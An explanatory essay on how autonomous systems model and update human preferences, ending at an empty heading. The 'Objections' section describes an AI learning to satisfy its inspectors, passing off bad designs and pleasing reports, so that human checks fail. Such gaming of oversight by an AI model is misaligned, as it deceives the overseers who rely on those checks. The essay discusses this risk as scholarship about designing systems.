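# Models of human preferences in autonomous systems, and how to keep them current

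## What a preference model is and why a system keeps one

A preference model represents what a person wants or considers right, and a system uses it to choose its actions. A film recommender keeps one for each viewer. Chatbot developers build them from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An autonomous system, which acts without waiting for an instruction at each step, depends on its preference model more than other software does because nobody reviews each action before it happens.

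A system built without an explicit preference model still has to rely on assumptions about people. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) gives the example of game-playing programs whose strategy assumes that the opponent will always make the best available move. That assumption is a model of a person, even though no programmer wrote it down as one. Similarly, a robot that sends family photographs every evening by default acts on a guess that everyone in the pictures would agree.

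Rich objected to asking people for their preferences instead of keeping a model, because the questions soon become too many and people are poor sources of information about themselves. Some do not know the answer, and others would prefer not to give it. She cited experiments by Nisbett and Wilson on how badly people report their own thinking. She also cited work by McGuire and Padawer-Singer, who found that people describing themselves tend to mention whatever sets them apart from the group they are in at the time, so their answers can depend on who else is present.

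### Rosa and her robot

Rosa is 78 and lives with a household robot. It orders her food, decides when to interrupt her, and may send pictures from its camera to her daughter. A paid carer also works in the home. The carer appears in some of the pictures and has to work around the robot, but has never set a preference on it.

Rosa is fictional, and her robot is more capable than the ones in homes today. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one of the nearest real cases, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory operates in a couple's apartment. Several times a day it rolls into the living room to remind Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, to eat lunch or drink water, and to ask him a yes-or-no question about whether he wants to exercise now. He decides whether to exercise, but the timing of the question depends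 on somebody's guess about his day.

*居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology fair, describes a robot dog that switches on the air conditioning according to the weather and its owner's habits. The owner can also tell it to do things "my usual way", and it will set the rice cooker accordingly. To follow that command, the robot needs a stored model of what the owner usually does. Physical skill remains a separate obstacle. According to the same report, Figure AI's robot completed about 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes that were not part of its training, and nobody has independently verified the result.

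Rosa's case shows some limits of asking. A robot that asks her whether this is a good moment has already interrupted her. If it asked her about every item on the shopping list, it would save her little effort. And even if she consents to a picture, the carer may mind being in it.

### Preferences, rewards and the people they belong to

In the simplest sense, a preference ranks two options, as when Rosa would rather have soup than fish. Economists commonly infer such rankings from what people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning adopted this idea of "revealed preference", along with the habit of expressing preferences as numbers. A reward function, often called a utility function, gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what is wanted more. If soup scores 3 and fish scores 2, a robot ordering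 for Rosa chooses soup. The robot can also use the numbers to weigh risks. If the shop has soup only half the time and an empty bag scores 0, ordering soup has an expected score of 1.5, so the robot does better to order fish. Whether such numbers can capture everything a person cares about is disputed, and that question belongs with the discussion of the forms a model can take.

An explicit model is a preference model that the system stores as a separate object, so that someone can read, date, test and correct it. Rosa's robot might store an entry that rules out interruptions between two and four in the afternoon, along with the date she asked for this. An implicit model is part of a trained policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. It has no separate entry for quiet afternoons, and whatever the training captured about them is stored in the same parameters as the skill of opening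 a fridge.

The two designs may behave identically on the day of delivery. But when Rosa gives up her nap, somebody can update the explicit model by changing one entry, whereas the implicit one requires retraining the policy and checking that nothing else has shifted. An explicit reward function also carries over better to new surroundings. If Rosa moves to another flat, a policy tuned to the old rooms may fail, but her view of fish won't have changed. Explicitness is a matter of degree, however. A reward function may itself be a large neural network, which engineers can date and test as a unit but can hardly read line by line.

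An affected person is anyone for whom the system's actions have consequences, whether or not that person uses or instructs it. The carer and the daughter are both affected people. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a drone that monitors wildlife and passes near people's houses. The residents have views about privacy but have never instructed the drone.

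Practical preferences concern convenience, taste and routine, such as Rosa's choice of soup. Ethical preferences concern what is right, fair, private or honest, such as her view on who may see her in a dressing gown. The same choice can come from either kind. Rosa may avoid pork because she dislikes it or because her religion forbids it, and a model that records only her purchases cannot distinguish the two reasons. The difference matters when the shop proposes a substitute containing pork, which would be a nuisance in the first case and a serious wrong in the second.

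Ethical preferences apply only within the law. Autili and colleagues use Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety rules set, and soft ethics, the choices left open within those limits. If the law forbids sending the carer's picture without consent, Rosa's wishes do not change that. If the law permits it, someone still has to find out what the carer thinks.

### The noisy-choice model

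People do not always choose what they like better. Rosa may prefer soup and still pick fish one evening in four. The noisy-choice model assumes that a person chooses the better option more often, though not always, the larger its advantage:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the values of the two options to the person, and b measures how consistently she chooses. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b increases, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. If b = 1 and the better option is worth 1 more than the other, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so she chooses the better option with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%.

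| Advantage of A over B | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

The formula has several names. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) calls it the Bradley–Terry model and credits Bradley and Terry (1952) and Luce (1959). Writers on robotics and alignment more often call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics, and apply it to any number of options by making each option's probability proportional to exp(b·u). Papers also define the consistency parameter differently. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) divides by its parameter where the formula above multiplies, so zero means perfect choice.

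Engineers mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate values from choices. If Rosa takes soup over fish on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so with b = 1 the estimated advantage of soup is 2.2. The method is the same in principle with thousands of comparisons. The computer searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

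Adding the same amount to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether Rosa enjoys soup or just dislikes it less than fish. The probabilities also depend only on the product of b and the advantage. In the table, a small advantage with b = 1 and twice that advantage with b = 0.5 both give 73%, so no number of choices between those two dishes can distinguish a mild preference that she follows steadily from a strong one that she follows erratically. Modellers often just set b to 1.

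The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between the numbers matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Rosa violates the last one whenever having soup on Monday makes her want something else on Tuesday. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the model as a local approximation, which seems right. The model is a convenient way to describe the scatter in people's answers, but it doesn't explain much about the reasons for their preferences.

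### The maintenance cycle

Keeping a preference model involves five activities, which repeat for as long as the system is in use. The system elicits preferences through questions, comparisons, ratings or observation. It represents what it has found, ideally with a note of the source and date, and acts on the result. Somebody, or a routine in the system, checks the model's predictions against what the person says and does. Where they disagree, the model may need revising, but a single odd choice can be noise, and a lasting change in what the person wants calls for a different response from a choice made on a bad evening.

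Self-adaptive software already runs a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and Autili and colleagues argue that it could also handle ethical preferences. They say most existing designs fix ethical rules before the system goes into service, even though people differ and their expectations change. They propose that designers specify in advance how the system will acquire, represent, update and enforce ethical preferences, and leave the preferences themselves to be filled in during operation. The paper sets out a research agenda but no working system, so it supports the case for such a loop without showing that anyone can build a good one.

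Acting and eliciting preferences overlap, because a robot can ask before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this choice as a small game in which a robot can act at once, announce the action and wait for the person's response, or switch itself off. Suppose that Rosa's robot has a picture ready for her daughter. It estimates a 70% chance that sending the picture is worth 4 to Rosa and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Sending at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot asks, and Rosa answers in line with her own interests, it sends the picture only if that is worth 4 to her. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.8 more than that of sending at once.

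The paper proves in general that if a person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows that the action could either help or harm. The gain shrinks as the person's answers become less reliable. If Rosa replied at random, asking would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to send the picture. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

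In the game, asking does not bother Rosa, which is unrealistic. If an interruption is worth -2 to her, asking is worth 0.8 and sending at once is again the better choice. How much she minds interruptions is also an entry in the preference model, and it determines how often the robot may ask about the other entries. An error in this entry is hard to discover, because a robot that overestimates how much she minds will seldom ask.

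### Origins

Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, already went through the whole cycle in 1979. It asked users for a few words about themselves and matched the words to stereotypes. Each resulting belief went into storage with a value, a confidence rating and a justification. One user, John Greene, included "jewish" among his words, and Grundy inferred an interest in religion. When he turned down a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun, the program went through its reasons for the suggestion, starting with those it rated least certain, until it reached the wrong one and corrected it. (Rich calls such models "implicit" because the system infers them. In the terms used here Grundy's model is explicit.)

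Rich observed 23 people using Grundy. They found 102 of 141 suggestions (72%) appealing when the program used its model, compared with 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. In the random condition, Grundy also chose at random which features of the book to mention, so some of the gap may come from better descriptions rather than better choices of book. Users were also judging books they had not yet read, based on those descriptions.

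Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the inference of preferences from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Ng and Russell instead assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward function behind it. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome the same reward fits any behaviour. They preferred the function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives, which is a sensible rule of thumb but doesn't guarantee finding what the person wants.

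Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates proposals from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), makes uncertainty about human preferences a design principle. The machine's only objective is to realise those preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell concedes that a designer may replace an uncertain objective with its average if no further evidence will arrive. If evidence keeps arriving, this no longer works, because a machine that treats the average as its objective has no reason to ask or wait. His proposal therefore depends on the machine receiving preference information throughout its working life. He leaves open how to decide for a person whose preferences change, and how to ensure that a machine has no incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy.

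## How preferences are represented, and whether they should be

Rosa's robot can store what it learns about her in different forms, and the form limits what anyone can do with the information later. A list of numbers is easy for the robot to calculate with but hard for Rosa to check. She can check a sentence at a glance, but the robot can't directly use it to weigh one wish against another. Designers can choose among at least five forms, and a real system may combine several.

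### Weights, conditional rankings and probabilities

The simplest way to represent preferences is to add up weights for each option's features. Suppose the robot gives 2 points to a warm dish and 1 point to a dish that is easy to chew. Soup is both, so it scores 3, while fish is only warm and scores 2. The robot can use the same weights to score a stew that Rosa has never ordered. If she gets new dentures and chewing stops being a problem, somebody can set the weight for chewing to 0, which updates every easy-to-chew dish at once. But a mistake in a weight also affects every dish with that feature.

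A weighted sum cannot easily represent wishes that depend on circumstances. If Rosa likes warm food in winter and cold food in a heatwave, no single weight for warmth is right. The designer can add a feature for warm food on hot days, but only after anticipating the need for it. A rule that scores each meal separately also cannot express Rosa's wish to eat fish no more than twice a week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing wishes that extend over time with temporal logics, which are formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events.

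A CP-net (conditional preference network) stores rankings and the conditions under which they hold. Rosa's might record that she prefers fish to soup when her daughter visits, soup to fish otherwise, and morning delivery to evening delivery. Each rule compares options that are alike in every other respect. When her daughter isn't visiting, soup in the morning therefore ranks first and fish in the evening ranks last. The rules do not rank soup in the evening against fish in the morning, because nobody has recorded whether the dish or the delivery time matters more to her.

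Weighted features would produce an answer even when a person has no settled preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour forms that can leave such comparisons open. But the robot still has to place an order, and a CP-net doesn't help it choose between options that the rules leave unranked. Nor does a CP-net help with risk, because a ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether it is worth gambling on the shop having soup.

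Unlike either of these forms, a probability distribution over reward functions records how likely an entry is to be wrong. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the robot starts with a set of candidate reward functions, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of the candidates that best explain Rosa's choices. Suppose one candidate values soup at 3 and fish at 2, the other has these values reversed, and both start at 50%. Under the noisy-choice model with b = 1, Rosa picks soup 73% of the time if the first candidate is right and 27% of the time if the second is. Each evening she picks soup multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by about 2.7. After three evenings of soup, its probability is 95%, and one evening of fish then lowers it to 88%.

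An assistance game uses this kind of estimate to choose actions. Rosa and the robot are two players who receive the same reward, calculated from Rosa's reward function. She knows that function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over candidates. The robot may order dinner, ask a question, or wait and watch, and it chooses the option with the highest expected reward, including the value of what it might learn. Rosa may also act to inform the robot, for instance by leaving a tin of soup on the counter. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning alone usually assumes she does not know the robot is watching. The earlier calculation about whether to send a picture or ask first was a small assistance game.

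This form handles uncertainty best, but it is harder to read. A realistic set of candidates may number in the thousands, and Rosa cannot sensibly change the 88% by hand. She can supply more evidence, or if the robot has kept a log, somebody can delete a misleading observation and recalculate.

### Text records

Language models have made it practical to store preferences as sentences, because a model can read them when it chooses an action. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose records with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations in which it applies) and its status. Rosa's robot might hold these three:

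| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions between two and four | Rosa said so on 3 March | At home, except for alarms | Active |
| Wants fish on Fridays | Four Friday orders in May | Dinners alone | Superseded |
| Wants a reminder to ring her sister | Rosa said so on 9 June | Sundays | Retracted |

A claim is superseded when a later preference replaces it, and retracted when the user asks the system to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true. Rosa may have withdrawn the reminder to ring her sister because it embarrasses her in front of the carer, even though she still wants to ring. A memory that deletes old entries keeps no record of whether a claim was superseded or retracted.

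HabitusMem uses a fairly small language model, called the "writer", to read the log of past conversations and the current request, and to produce the records that bear on that request. A larger model then uses these records to answer or act. The paper justifies the design with the mathematics of a probability distribution over a changing preference state, but the program doesn't calculate these probabilities, so a reader has to judge the strength of a claim from the evidence field. The writer rebuilds its records whenever the log or the request changes, so if Rosa edited a record directly, her edit would disappear at the next rebuild unless it also went into the log.

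Lu and colleagues tested the design with two large models, Qwen and DeepSeek, as agents. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions that depended on a user's history, the agents answered 53.7% and 48.4% correctly, which was 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points better than with the best rival form of compact memory. Agents that read the full history scored about 57% and 52%, but read roughly 60 times as much text. On 771 shopping, booking and travel tasks, the agents with HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on about 13% of tasks. When given a profile built from the users' annotated preferences instead, Qwen did so on 12% and DeepSeek on 16%, so knowing the user's preferences was far from enough to complete the tasks reliably.

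Most of HabitusMem's advantage on the questions came from training the writer to select what the current request needs. When the researchers withheld the request from the writer, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. When they trained a version to write plain sentences without the evidence, scope and status fields, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. These fields may be more useful to a person inspecting the memory than to the agent, but the researchers did not test whether users can find and correct errors in the records.

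Commercial assistants also keep text about their users, and ChatGPT and Claude changed their designs in opposite directions in 2026. ChatGPT's first memory, launched in 2024, was a list of separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the assistant wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember", and that they tended to go out of date. In the new design, a background process reads many past conversations and maintains a broader summary. Claude's older memory was a summary that the system updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a replacement that saves short files by topic during the conversation. The user can read, edit or delete each file.

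A background process can revise a whole summary at once, which should help keep it current. Separate files make it easier to see exactly what a correction changes. Both designs leave gaps between what the user sees and what the system holds. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details, and that the option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original source. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation leaves the related entries in Claude's files, whereas the older summary dropped material from deleted conversations.

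Google's Gemini relies more on data the user already has elsewhere. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. A user who wants Gemini to forget a fact from one of these apps must delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app. Google explains that if the user does only one of these, Gemini might still find the fact in the remaining source.

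Public evidence on how well these memories work comes mainly from the companies. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Even the higher rate would be poor for a robot that handles someone's food allergies.

### Hard limits and ranked principles

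The fifth form suits ethical preferences. It first removes every action that breaks a hard limit, then uses a ranking of principles to choose among the rest. For Rosa's robot, one hard limit might rule out any picture that shows the carer without her consent. If several actions remain, the robot uses Rosa's ranking to choose. That ranking may put Rosa's privacy above her daughter's reassurance on ordinary days and reverse the order after a fall.

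Paola Inverardi and colleagues have developed this idea in the EXOSOUL project at the University of L'Aquila. *Exosoul*, by Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, argues that autonomous systems take over decisions that should belong to the individual. It proposes a personal "software exoskeleton", a program that stands between a user and the digital services she deals with. The project's website describes components that would connect the user to these services and enforce her ethical preferences in the exchanges.

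Such a program needs an ethical profile of its user. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, present people with realistic dilemmas and ask them to choose and justify their choice. They represent the results as dispositions, properties that appear only when something triggers them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Rosa is modest even when the camera is off. Asking for reasons could distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons, as with the two motives for avoiding pork.

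Few people will work through dozens of dilemmas before using a new device. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), another EXOSOUL paper, groups users by their answers to general questions and recommends privacy settings to match. These questions were suitable in a test on data about fitness applications. The method descends from Grundy's stereotypes and has the same weakness, since a user may differ from her group in the setting that matters to her. The test covered only privacy, and the paper leaves other ethical dimensions to future work.

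*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) applies ethical profiles to robots. Its two example users rank the same six dispositions in different orders. A profile can come from the user at registration, from default values that later adapt, or from feedback. The paper treats these preferences as soft constraints, which count against an action without forbidding it.

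If a strict ranking puts Rosa's privacy above her daughter's reassurance, the robot withholds a picture because it shows an untidy kitchen, even when the daughter has heard nothing for two days. Soft constraints avoid this, but they bring back the problem of choosing how much weight to give privacy and reassurance. A strict ranking is easier to read and to verify by formal proof, but it seems best to reserve it for the few principles Rosa would never compromise on.

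The five forms differ in what a person can do with them:

| Form | Readable part | What can carry a date | How to correct it | How it leaves things uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | Weights, if the features have plain names | Each weight | Change a weight, which affects many options | Only if each weight has a range |
| CP-net | Each rule | Each rule | Replace one rule | Leaves some pairs unranked |
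| Distribution over reward functions | Averages and leading candidates | Observations in a log | Add or remove evidence and recalculate | Gives every candidate a probability |
| Text records | Whole sentences | Each record | Edit, supersede or retract a record | Describes the evidence in words |
| Hard limits with ranked principles | The limits and the order | Each limit and each ranking | Change a limit or the order for one context | Allows ties, but little else |

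A combination looks sensible for Rosa. Text records could hold her quiet hours and her reasons, a small probability model could estimate her taste in food, and hard limits could protect the carer. The drawback of combining forms is that correcting a text record does not change the robot's shopping if the shopping program uses separate weights that nobody updates.

### The case for an explicit model

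The argument for keeping an explicit model starts from the premise that a system cannot always ask. Even when asking is easy, nobody may be there to answer. Rosa may be asleep or unconscious, and the carer may be off duty, when the robot prepares a picture with her in it. Doing nothing until someone responds also has consequences, most obviously if Rosa is lying on the kitchen floor, and a policy of always waiting rests on the assumption that people would rather have a delay than a mistake.

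The second premise is that a system that acts without asking must predict what people want or will accept. This is true only in a weak sense, because the prediction may be a designer's fixed assumption about older people in general, which does not require the robot to have a model of Rosa. Whether it needs one depends on how much people differ. Hardly anyone wants a robot to leave the gas on, so a general rule is enough there. People differ a great deal about naps and soup, so a personal model is more useful for those decisions.

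The third premise is that people can correct a prediction if they can read it. For this to work, the file has to be legible and include what actually influences the system, which an incomplete summary does not. Somebody also has to look at the file, and the system has to follow the corrected version.

HabitusMem tests whether systems follow their records. Lu and colleagues wrote short artificial histories on ten topics and varied one detail at a time. When the user withdrew a preference, the writer correctly marked it as retracted in all ten cases, but the Qwen agent answered the next question correctly in only one case and DeepSeek in two. When a new preference replaced an old one, each agent answered correctly in nine cases. DeepSeek also tended to apply preferences meant for occasions with a partner when the user was alone. It got only two of those ten questions right, although the records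 stated the condition.

The test was small, with ten invented cases per condition, but the failure on retractions is too large to put down to chance. This failure weakens the third premise, because Rosa could read her record, find it correct and still get the reminder she had cancelled. Because they had the records, however, the researchers could trace the fault to the agents. With an implicit model they would have seen only the wrong answers. For simple entries, a designer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software enforce the record. A few lines of code can check the clock before the robot speaks, so that enforcing Rosa's quiet hours doesn't depend on a language model.

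The argument therefore supports modeling preferences explicitly where people differ, asking them is often impractical, and the designer can make the system act on the recorded preferences. It does not show that every preference should be modeled this way.

### Objections

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that modelling people can make failures harder to detect. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work. In their example, an AGI designs a city's transport network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. The inspectors apply the same judgement that the system has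 learned to satisfy, so their inspection is no longer an independent check.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all draft designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system learns to please inspectors and 60% of bad designs pass, that chance falls to 60%, even though the inspectors are working exactly as before.

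Kumar and Garrabrant also consider programming errors. A system that pursues the wrong goal will probably do less harm if the goal is an abstract puzzle than if it is human preferences with the sign flipped. Knowledge of people's mistakes and blind spots would help a faulty system manipulate them. And if a system works to satisfy someone's values, outsiders can try to control it by threatening what that person values. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive, but they ask for more practical research on systems without human models. They acknowledge that even the specification of a transport network contains information about people, because the network is for them, and that goals written without reference to people tend to omit things people care about.

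A household robot can follow the advice only to a limited extent, because it needs some model of what Rosa eats to order her dinner. It still needs independent checks. If it learns from her approval of its weekly reports, it may learn to write reports that please her, so somebody should also check what is in the fridge. Storing preferences explicitly helps a little, because a designer can keep the preference model away from the component that writes the reports. But the separation will never be complete, because the system also learns about its overseers from their oversight.

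Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preference satisfaction a system's goal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the results vary with time and context, so the system has no clear target when preferences change or conflict. They also doubt that one number can represent a person's values, except in narrow tasks where the person will put everything on a single scale. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would follow norms for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

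A good home help knocks before entering and doesn't share pictures of colleagues, whatever the employer might prefer. In Rosa's home, such norms protect the carer and give the robot a sensible default on the first day, when it knows nothing about Rosa.

However, the norms for home helps don't settle whether Rosa gets soup or fish. A good assistant finds out which she prefers, so the role itself requires a preference model. The disagreement is then about how much authority that model should have. On the role-based view, a good assistant takes Rosa's wishes into account as evidence, but gives no weight to a wish to film the carer secretly. That seems a better account of most ethical preferences than maximising what Rosa wants. Someone still has to decide who takes part in negotiating the norms, and the agreed norms will need dates and revisions too.

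Privacy is an argument against storing profiles at all. A record of when Rosa sleeps, what she eats and who visits her would be useful to a burglar, an insurer or a quarrelling relative. In *AI memory explained*, Kumari quotes Anirban Mukherji, the head of a security company, warning that attackers may try to manipulate an assistant into acting across every account it can reach. Another executive, Sriram Subramanya, points out that the list of memories shown to users may leave out deeper layers of stored data. Users can rarely verify that deleted data is gone from every layer.

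An implicit model does not remove this danger, because a policy trained on Rosa's habits also contains information about them, and she cannot inspect it. Still, an explicit record is easier to copy and understand. The best protection is to store less. Claude's memory excludes health, religion and several other sensitive subjects unless users switch them on, but ethical preferences often concern these subjects. A robot that stores nothing about religion may mistake Rosa's refusal of pork for a matter of taste. It could store a strict ban on pork, including substitutes, without the reason. That protects her better, although anyone who reads the entry may guess the reason, and the robot will be less able to work out whether she would eat gelatine.

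Requests to forget are harder to satisfy than they look. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture. The system writes a record that names this preference and marks it as retracted. The agent needs the name to recognise and avoid suggestions based on the preference. Such a record is appropriate if Rosa only wants the robot to stop mentioning something. If she wants the information gone, the robot has to delete the record and its sources, and it may then learn the same thing about her again.

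## Why a model can be wrong from the start

A preference model can be wrong on the day the robot arrives, before Rosa's preferences have changed. The robot may have too little data. If it has seen her choose only two dinners, its estimate is unreliable, and another month of dinners will improve it. The model may also be misspecified, which means that its assumptions cannot fit Rosa, and more dinners only make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Finally, her preferences may be unidentifiable, which means that her behaviour fits several incompatible sets of preferences equally well, and more of the same behaviour will not show which set is hers.

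### Behaviour that fits several preferences

In the noisy-choice model, an advantage of 1 for soup with b = 1 predicts the same choices as an advantage of 0.5 with b = 2, which is a simple case of unidentifiability. The difference matters when the robot has to weigh Rosa's wish against someone else's. Suppose she and the carer share a lunch, and fish is worth 0.7 more than soup to the carer. To maximize their total points, the robot should make soup if Rosa's advantage is 1 and fish if it is 0.5.

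Economists have the same difficulty when they model people who plan ahead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a unique answer requires further restrictions on the rewards, the person's beliefs or how much she cares about the future. Sometimes a researcher can supply a restriction. For example, a player serving in a match presumably wants to win, so the researcher can treat the reward as known and infer the player's beliefs instead, but nobody can treat the reward as known for Rosa's dinners.

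Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is far worse if people's mistakes are also unknown. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns what a person wants into what she does. The planner includes all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. The robot has to infer both parts from her behaviour alone.

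Suppose Rosa always orders soup rather than fish. A rational Rosa gives soup 3 points and fish 2, and picks the higher score. An anti-rational Rosa gives soup −3 and fish −2, and picks the lower score. A rule-following Rosa gives both dishes 0 and orders soup out of habit. All three order the same dish, but a helpful robot would serve soup to the rational Rosa and keep it away from the anti-rational one. The rule-following Rosa would be equally satisfied with either dish.

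The same trick works for any behaviour and any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Watching Rosa in more kitchens doesn't help. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answers are behaviour too, and the anti-rational Rosa would also say she likes soup. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

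### Whether simplicity settles the matter

A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the anti-rational Rosa, even though she sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning the rational Rosa into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the two programs are almost the same length.

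Compactness does not rule out the rule-follower, even though the rule-follower seems easier to dismiss. A list of what Rosa does in every possible situation would be enormous, while a few goals and a competent planner are compact. But if goals and a planner are the shortest way to generate her behaviour, the rule-follower's program can also contain them, compute what they would lead her to do, and treat the result as a rule. This adds only a few lines, so a compact program that contains goals is not evidence that Rosa wants those goals.

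The paper also claims that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must specify which of Rosa's actions were mistakes and how serious they were. The support for this conjecture is qualitative. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, individuals change their minds about which choice was rational, and centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple account that everyone accepts.

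Program length also depends on the programming language. The paper acknowledges that the correct explanation could be a single character in a contrived language, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a weak objection, because nobody could design the contrived language without already knowing the correct explanation. A better objection is that explanations that are "almost" equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. Simplicity rules commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a difference of just 10 bits makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the other. The proof limits how much the rational and the anti-rational Rosa can differ in length, but doesn't establish which is simpler. Simplicity might happen to favour the right one, but a designer has no grounds for relying on that.

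The designer does better to assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, which immediately rules out the anti-rational Rosa. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wishes and lapses.

Less extreme cases are harder. Say Rosa eats biscuits at eleven at night and tells the carer the next morning that she wishes she hadn't. The robot could conclude that she wanted the biscuits and expressed regret out of politeness, or that she preferred not to eat them and had a lapse. It can't decide between these explanations by assuming that she usually acts in her own interest.

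### The restaurant that delivers late

Rosa can order from a Greek or an Italian restaurant at the same price. She values Greek food 1 point more than Italian, but the Greek restaurant always delivers late, which lowers its value to her by 3 points. The Greek restaurant is therefore 2 points worse overall, and with b = 1 she picks it 12% of the time. The robot's model includes only cuisine and price. Because the prices are equal, the robot attributes the whole difference to the food and infers that she values Greek food 2 points less than Italian.

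More orders make this worse. The standard error falls from about 0.3 after 100 orders to about 0.1 after 1,000, but the estimate stays centred on −2 when the true value is +1. Checking the model against Rosa's past orders would not reveal the error, because the model predicts the 12% correctly. The error becomes visible only when a punctual Greek restaurant opens. Rosa would choose it over the Italian one 73% of the time, but the robot may never suggest it.

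Adding delivery time to the model removes the misspecification but does not correct the estimate. While the Greek restaurant is always late and the Italian one never is, her orders fit a dislike of Greek food as well as they fit a dislike of waiting. The fault is now unidentifiability, which different circumstances can resolve. This is how often she would choose the Greek restaurant under each explanation:

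| Deliveries | She dislikes Greek food (food −2, lateness 0) | She dislikes waiting (food +1, lateness −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek late, Italian on time | 12% | 12% |
| Both late | 12% | 73% |
| Both on time | 12% | 73% |
| Greek on time, Italian late | 12% | 98% |

A few evenings when the Italian restaurant is late would separate the two explanations. The robot could also ask Rosa whether she'd like Greek food if it came by six.

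Robotics researchers have studied corrections about something missing from the robot's model. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method by Bobu and colleagues that estimates how well the known features explain a person's correction, which could help detect a bad fit during operation. A related method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, teaches the robot a new feature through example movements. To show that the robot should not pass over a laptop, a person guides it from above the laptop to somewhere clear of it. *Environment Edits* also lets the person move the laptop while the robot's path stays the same, so that only the laptop can explain the difference. Rosa could similarly compare two identical meals with different delivery times, though someone still has to suspect that delivery time matters.

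### Misreading information and plans

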